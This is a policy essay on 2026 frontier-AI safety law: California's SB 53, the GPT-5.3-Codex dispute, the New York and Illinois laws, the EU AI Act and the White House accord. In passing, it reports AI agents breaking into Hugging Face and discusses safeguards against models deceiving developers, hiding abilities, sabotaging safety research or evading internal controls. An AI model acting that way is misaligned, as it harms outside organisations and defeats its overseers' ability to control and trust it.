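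Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model counts if the model uses it to escape its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. OpenAI therefore probably did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known AI security incident of the year. It might have had to if its agents had deceived it during the break-in, since their cyber test was not designed to provoke deception.

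From January 2027, the state must publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported to it. The summary could become a modest counterpart to the register of toxic releases that let researchers test Responsible Care, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so nobody will be able to use it to compare developers.

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* defends SB 53's general approach. Ziosi and the other writers argue that acting too early could lock in rules that do not work, while waiting could leave people unprotected. The law lets companies design their own safeguards but makes them disclose evidence, which legislators can use to write better rules later. The writers say its success will depend partly on which companies it covers, how detailed the frameworks must be, and how officials sort the incident reports. They also want California to ensure it receives enough information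 about serious incidents, which is a sensible priority because the law defines them narrowly.

The "verify" part is limited so far. Officials can read incident reports and confidential summaries, and employees who manage these risks can report violations without retaliation. But the law does not provide for inspections inside companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

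### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had apparently released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

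OpenAI denied breaking the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said it needed these safeguards only if a model had high cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in this model. Fortune (2026) reported at the release that OpenAI had added other protections, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced functions. Those mainly address misuse by people, while the Midas Project was asking about protection against the model itself.

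OpenAI's defence holds only if the framework required the safeguards solely for autonomous models and this model was not autonomous. If the framework required them for every model rated High, OpenAI broke its promise regardless of the model's autonomy. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for autonomy and relies on proxies. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing long tasks without help.

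OpenAI also conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 53, found the same documents unambiguous. The dispute shows how much a company can gain by writing its own rules loosely. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, but they also tend to be reluctant to punish anyone under an unclear rule, and no court has yet said which principle applies to a safety framework. SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but not good-faith failures to follow a framework. An honest misreading might therefore still be a violation, though presumably a less severe one.

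The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No lawsuit, settlement or fine over the release appears to have become public by November 2026. This neither clears OpenAI nor supports the allegation, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials are investigating the claim, examined and rejected it, or never looked at it.

Even a successful case against OpenAI would cost it little. A $1 million fine is less than an hour's revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year. The fine could be larger if a court found several violations, but the law does not specify how to count them. Losing would probably hurt OpenAI's reputation more than its finances.

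### The incentive to promise less

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53's minimum requirement is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company can be fined for running nine tests after promising ten, even though it would have complied by promising five and running five. This gives companies a reason to remove any promise they might not keep.

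The strength of this incentive depends on the penalty. Suppose a promised test would delay a release by two weeks and cost the company $10 million in sales, and skipping it carries a 30 per cent chance of a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $300,000, which alone would neither persuade the company to run the test nor give it much reason to remove the promise. With a fine of $100 million, the expected fine rises to $30 million. A company that had made the promise would then keep it, but a company revising its framework would have a much stronger reason to leave it out. Raising the fine without setting minimum requirements could therefore lead companies to follow their frameworks more closely but promise less in them.

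Some evidence suggests that this is happening, but it isn't conclusive. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic ended its promise to pause unilaterally, but it gave competition as its reason and had loosened parts of its policy before the law existed. Its separate document for legal duties is more suggestive, since a developer can put ambitious goals in one document and commitments it is less likely to break in the one that is legally enforceable.

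However, scorecards reward companies for detailed promises, and employees and customers may too. The duty to publish and justify changes also makes it harder to drop a promise quietly. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a legislature could require a few basic commitments, such as testing every frontier model for help with biological weapons before release, without prescribing which test to use.

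### New York and Illinois

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Like SB 1047, the New York bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after the legislature's leaders had agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's 15 days.

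This is the best example of displacement so far, though the weaker measure was another state's law rather than a company's pledge. Hochul might have insisted on similar changes even if California had done nothing, since Newsom had vetoed a comparable ban the year before. But with SB 53, she had a finished text to copy and a respectable reason to copy it, since companies would not have to follow two sets of rules.

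Illinois used the same model for a stronger law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. It uses much the same definitions and thresholds as the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but adds the audits that California had dropped. The audits start on 1 January 2028, according to Illinois Senate GOP (2026). Large developers will also have to report critical incidents within 72 hours.

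Under the Illinois law, an auditor will check each year whether a developer follows its own framework. Akerman, a law firm, says neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify this. The Illinois law also gives auditors rights of access and contains rules on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. If those rules work as intended, a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex would no longer depend on a watchdog group reading public documents.

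The audits have two weaknesses, however. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the developer hires the auditor, the same arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat. And because the auditor checks the developer against its own framework, the audit can find broken promises but can't fault the developer for promising too little. Audits therefore give developers more reason to promise less, since someone is more likely to notice when they break a promise.

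### California's verifiers

California has started to regulate the people who would do such audits. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets up a system of "independent verification organisations" that can assess AI models. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it "a voluntary flexible framework" in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The state must certify the first of these organisations by January 2028, but developers do not have to use them.

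Under the June 2026 version of SB 813, meeting a minimum standard would show that a system complied with state law, and meeting an advanced standard would show that it went substantially further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) notes that the bill created no liability solely for missing either standard. Technology trade associations still opposed it, perhaps because they expected a voluntary standard to become compulsory later, or to influence courts and insurers in the meantime. Companies could also use voluntary certification as advertising, especially certification to the advanced standard. The bill addressed this by requiring a prominent notice that a standard is not a state endorsement of any model.

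The two states' laws could complement each other. Illinois requires audits, and California is deciding who is fit to do them. Both systems are due to start in January 2028. If developers chose their Illinois auditors from California's registry, that would provide some protection against companies hiring the most lenient auditor.

Neither California law settles who should pay. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of computing. OpenAI, the company under investigation, provided it for free. The investigators also used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. This does not mean that METR was lenient, and its findings embarrassed OpenAI. But few evaluators could afford many such investigations without the developer's help.

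Anthropic's position has changed, and it now calls for more than either law requires. In 2024 it expected some third-party testing to become compulsory eventually, but wanted governments and companies to experiment first. By June 2026, according to the committee's analysis, Amodei wanted compulsory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wrote that governments should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. These measures would go well beyond SB 53 and, in some respects, beyond the bill that Newsom vetoed.

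### The European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

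A code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants, including the developers. The text became looser in places. An earlier draft required developers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft made that optional. The final code calls for outside evaluators unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

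Like the American laws, the code has developers write their own frameworks and set their own risk thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on this approach. The European code leaves less to the company because it names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The requirement to assess manipulation may explain why OpenAI included it again in the document it wrote for its legal duties, after dropping it from the critical risks in its own framework. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation. If the European code was the reason, the law led OpenAI to restore a commitment it had given up.

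In July 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, will now begin in December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began in August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

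### Small firms and stopped releases

The table compares the main laws, with SB 1047 included as a reference point.

| Law | Main duty | Who is covered | Verifier | Who pays the verifier | Maximum penalty | Enforcement by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Prevent critical harm; no release at unreasonable risk | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Yearly auditor | Developer | 10% of the cost of training compute; 30% for repeats | None, never in force |
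| SB 53, California | Publish and follow own framework | Over 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million revenue | None required | – | $1 million per violation | One public allegation, no known fine |
| RAISE Act, New York | Much the same | Much the same | No audit required | – | $1 million; $3 million for repeats | In force from January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Much the same, plus audits | Much the same | Yearly auditor from 2028 | Developer | Fines, with a separate level for repeats | In force from January 2027 |
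| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Standards for verifiers and auditors | Those who volunteer; registered auditors | Certified organisations | Not settled | None for developers that do not take part | In force from January 2027 |
| AI Act, European Union | Assess and reduce systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ operations, at any revenue | The Commission; outside evaluators under the code | Developer, under the code | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | No known fine |

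The American thresholds spare small firms, so the text of these laws gives little support to the charge that they crush start-ups. The developer in the earlier example, with $50 million in revenue and a $5 million audit bill, would not need an audit in Illinois. A company just above $500 million would pay about 1 per cent of its revenue for the same audit, which is unlikely to ruin it. In California, a company below the revenue threshold that trains a very large model must publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53's section on fines names only large developers.

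Under the exemption, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could train a dangerous model without having to publish a framework. A company that grows quickly also gets a grace period, because the exemption is based on revenue from the previous calendar year. Europe's rule avoids both problems because it depends only on the model, but it can therefore place the full duties on a small developer.

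The charge of raising rivals' costs is more plausible when the rivals are other large developers. In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger protection against models that evade a company's internal controls. The proposal has a good public reason behind it, because it would fill the gap in SB 53's definition of an incident.

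The proposal would also require rivals to pay for something OpenAI had already decided to do. Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to OpenAI's computing bill. If similar monitoring did the same to a rival's, a $1 billion training run would cost the rival another $200 million, while the law would add little to OpenAI's costs. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" around established developers by burdening "smaller upstarts", though he thought it might also be a necessary protection. The present revenue threshold would exempt most upstarts, so the cost would fall on companies such as Anthropic, Google and Meta. OpenAI would still gain a competitive advantage, and economic theory suggests that an advantage over these companies is worth more to it than one over firms too small to affect its prices.

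None of the American laws in force or due to take effect in January appears to let a state block a release. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have banned releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but neither ban got past the state's governor. Of the surviving laws in the table, only the EU's lets officials take a model off the market, and the Commission has had that power for only a few months. OpenAI itself decided to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. If it had released the model, California could have sought a fine only if the release broke OpenAI's framework or one of the state law's reporting rules, and the model would have stayed on sale during the court case.

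## Voluntary accords and federal proposals in Washington

No American state can block the release of a dangerous model, but Congress could give the federal government that power. By mid-September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). None of the main safety bills had become law by early December. The White House produced two voluntary measures that year: an executive order in June and an accord with six companies in September.

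This looks like displacement, but the timing proves little without some sign that the voluntary measures cost a stronger rule support.

### The June order

President Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May in front of invited technology executives. The draft asked developers to show the government their most powerful models 90 days before release. In the hours before the ceremony, Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser until March, phoned the president. They argued that even a voluntary 90-day wait would slow American companies against Chinese ones, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), which cites Semafor. Trump cancelled the ceremony, and on 2 June he privately signed a version with a 30-day wait, which was longer than the two weeks or so that executives had wanted.

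Under the order, several agencies design a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models* explains that developers of these models can then choose whether to give the government access for up to 30 days before release.

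Influence is rarely this well documented, since the people, their request and the resulting change are all known, but the change was small. An Axios source also credited Sacks with making the scheme voluntary and ruling out compulsory licences, but *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the May draft already did both. The phone calls can therefore explain little more than a 60-day cut to a review that any developer could refuse. The industry was also divided, as OpenAI broadly supported the original draft.

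Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said that before the order "we were willing to talk", according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. Her remark is the one hint that the order may have spoiled the chance of a deal in Congress. But when asked whether Congress could pass anything in 2026, she answered "It's June", so the lack of time left in the year may have mattered more. AI companies hoped the order would have the opposite effect and strengthen their case for a federal law.

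### One page and four layers

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keeps them from breaking into other systems.
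2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must hold back a model, so on that point the accord is weaker than the promises companies made in Seoul two years earlier.

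On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the later date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors could start work a month before the companies have minimum standards for them to check.

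If the companies keep to these dates, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. Many developers already had internal safety teams, but an outside auditor would be a real change for any signatory that doesn't have one. Each company will hire its own auditor, however, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system.

### The bill that Ted Cruz stopped

Also on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would have created a safety board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Warner asked for unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).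 Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives Cruz's reasons for objecting to the bill. He thought it gave the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said federal standards must deal with the patchwork of state laws, warned against hasty legislation, and invoked the race with China. He was working on his own bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The accord was not among his reported reasons, and it is unclear whether he objected before or after the signing.

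The obstacles predated the accord. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window for action before the November elections as essentially shut. The same day, Senator Rand Paul objected to a Republican bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. On the morning of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled.

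A failed request for unanimous consent is poor evidence of how close a bill was to passing. If each of the other 99 senators independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the request would still fail 63 per cent of the time.

House Speaker Mike Johnson's response better supports the displacement claim. After the White House meeting, he resisted calls for regulation and praised the industry's "statement of principles" instead of describing a possible law. He also had more power than Cruz over whether the House would vote on anything. But he had already argued in mid-September that rushing to regulate would lose the race to China, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The accord gave him a better answer to reporters but does not appear to have changed his position.

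The accord also had little time to displace legislation, because Warner expected Congress to be away until after the 3 November election. Democrats then won both chambers, and the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, has since been getting stricter. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is adding audits of recursive self-improvement and more incident reporting, and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The bill already let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

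| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside check | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | In force, voluntary | Government access for up to 30 days before release | None |
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | Auditor hired by the company | None |
| Warner's bill | Blocked in September | Board access at least 45 days before release | Enforceable standards and security controls |
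| FRONTIER Act | Under revision | Independent audits | Emergency suspension by the Commerce Secretary |

An election can hide displacement, since the bill might have become even stricter without the accord. The new Congress will provide a fairer test. If a legislator who has backed compulsory audits stops supporting them in 2027 and cites the auditors that the companies have already hired, that would be the evidence of displacement that has been missing so far.

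### What the companies asked for

By mid-September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk were all asking for more government oversight, while Trump led the opposition, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). The three executives' proposals differ in who would hold the power.

OpenAI wanted compulsory national rules, and its June blueprint already included mandatory review of models. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favoured a standards body funded largely by industry, which would make it dependent,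 like FINRA, on money from the firms it polices.

Evaluators who work inside a company should see more than visitors do, but they also have more to lose if the company turns against them. METR relied on free computing from OpenAI and had to let Anthropic redact its review, yet its findings embarrassed OpenAI and contradicted Anthropic. An evaluator's past candour is reassuring, but its contract matters more for the future. An evaluator has reason to be careful about what it writes if the developer can end the placement after a bad report or cut the report before the public reads it.

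Coordination raises a legal problem because competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the accord's promise of regular meetings on standards may raise similar concerns. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an antitrust exemption so that developers can cooperate on safety.

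Whether such an exemption would protect the leading companies depends on whom their agreement binds. Suppose three leading developers agree to wait six months, and a fourth is a year behind them. If the agreement binds only those three, the fourth halves the gap, but if the law makes everyone wait, it stays a year behind. Critics therefore have more reason to worry about an exemption if it comes with a power to impose the agreement on other companies.

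### The moat

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". In September, Sacks told the companies to go ahead and regulate themselves, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

Together these remarks suggest a serious argument that a company asking the government to restrain everyone must want something it can't get alone, such as an assurance that no rival will take its customers while it waits. If it believes its next model is dangerous, it can already hold that model back on its own. Under the accord, five of the leading developers and the main supplier of their chips will meet regularly to write standards. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these standards into law "over time". Even if everyone acts in good faith, a newcomer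 in 2028 could then face rules written by its competitors and enforced by evaluators who trained at those same companies.

A company can stop alone, but this may achieve much less than if its rivals stopped too. In Gan's race model, a common rule reduces the risk of catastrophe far more than one careful laboratory can. We would expect a company to want its rivals to stop whether it cared about safety or market share, so we can't infer its motive from the request alone.

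The details of the proposals weaken the charge of regulatory capture. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, so most start-ups would be exempt, at least until training on that scale becomes cheap. The proposals would also cost their supporters money. A compulsory 90-day review of finished models, the length in the draft order that OpenAI supported, would have lasted longer than the 75 days between the company's launches of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

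Some defenders also point to the industry's record of opposing strict rules, such as OpenAI's and Meta's resistance to SB 1047. That record is some evidence for their view, but a developer may oppose a rule when it is short of money and support the same rule once it has lawyers, auditors and a lead to protect.

### Seeking regulation and escaping it

Critics accuse AI companies both of wanting regulation and of avoiding it, and there was evidence for each charge in 2026, partly because the companies disagreed with one another. In May, OpenAI supported a 90-day review that Meta's chief executive helped to stop. Musk also lobbied against the review in May, but he asked for oversight in September. He may have changed his mind after the summer's security incidents, or he may prefer calling for oversight in general to accepting a specific order with a set date.

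A single federal statute might require every large developer to have an audit while also cancelling stricter state rules. A company that supported it would be seeking federal regulation and escaping state regulation at the same time. According to Semafor, a person familiar with the industry's thinking said that companies were growing impatient because states were getting ahead of federal pre-emption (the overriding of state law).

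The amendments that companies request would help distinguish their motives. A company that wants to burden rivals should ask for low thresholds and for expensive procedures that it already follows. One that wants to avoid regulation should ask for high thresholds, small fines and preemption of state law. A company mainly concerned with danger should accept duties that it does not yet meet, and support the bill even if it leaves stricter state laws in place. OpenAI's position in June partly fits this last motive, since it urged Congress to build on state measures, including the relatively strong Illinois law that Anthropic also supports, though Congress could build on those measures and still replace them.

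Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act is a good case for this test. In November she proposed letting more protective state laws stand. If a company supported the July version but opposes the new one because of this change, its opposition will show how much it valued pre-emption.

### The FTC inquiry

Ferguson has also opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. According to Baker Botts, it concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and will probably force executives to testify and hand over documents. The testimony and documents could provide the internal evidence on safety-washing that outsiders have lacked. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking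 into outside systems. Internal documents could show whether that is accurate, and whether OpenAI was telling customers the opposite at the time.

The inquiry might give the accord some force. The FTC has long treated broken public promises, especially about privacy, as deception. If a signatory advertised an independent audit that never took place, the commission could argue that the company had misled its customers. It would be harder to pursue a company that made the promise to the president but never mentioned it to customers.

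Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials whose task includes keeping America ahead in AI, and his commission has proposed that federal law already overrides some state AI rules. He could still run a thorough investigation, but if it ended quietly, outsiders would have trouble telling whether the companies had done nothing wrong or the government had lost interest.

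### Overriding state law

Pre-emption is the most direct form of displacement, because the text of a law can cancel a stronger one and nobody has to guess what legislators were thinking. The federal government has tried several versions, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recount:

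- July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- December 2025: Trump orders a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and makes states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- March 2026: The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- July 2026: The FTC seeks comments on a statement that federal law overrides conflicting state rules. Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports.
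- November 2026: Trahan proposes that more protective state laws should survive.

None of these had overridden a state law by statute, but pressure from Washington worked in other ways. In February the White House told a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill much like California's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one, based on notices to the public, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

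In both states, federal officials opposed a stronger rule that had a realistic chance of passing or was already law. These cases are therefore better evidence of weakened regulation than the bill that Cruz stopped. They aren't displacement in the strict sense, because officials opposed the stronger rule directly and had no weaker federal law to offer in its place. The Utah bill's heaviest duties would have fallen on developers earning at least $500 million a year, so its failure spared large companies those duties but did not protect them from smaller competitors.

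One can support a single national rule without wanting a weak one. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and passed 131, according to CCIA, a technology trade association, and complying with dozens of different reporting rules would occupy staff who could be testing models. CCIA's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is less persuasive, because about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumes would follow.

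Trahan's approach would keep the federal law as a minimum and let states go further. That protects Illinois's audits, but it leaves companies with some of the patchwork they complain about. It also requires someone to decide which law is "more protective". A state might require incident reports within 72 hours but no audit, while the federal law required an audit but allowed 30 days for reports. The developer would have to meet both stricter duties if courts compared the laws duty by duty, but only one if they compared the laws as a whole.
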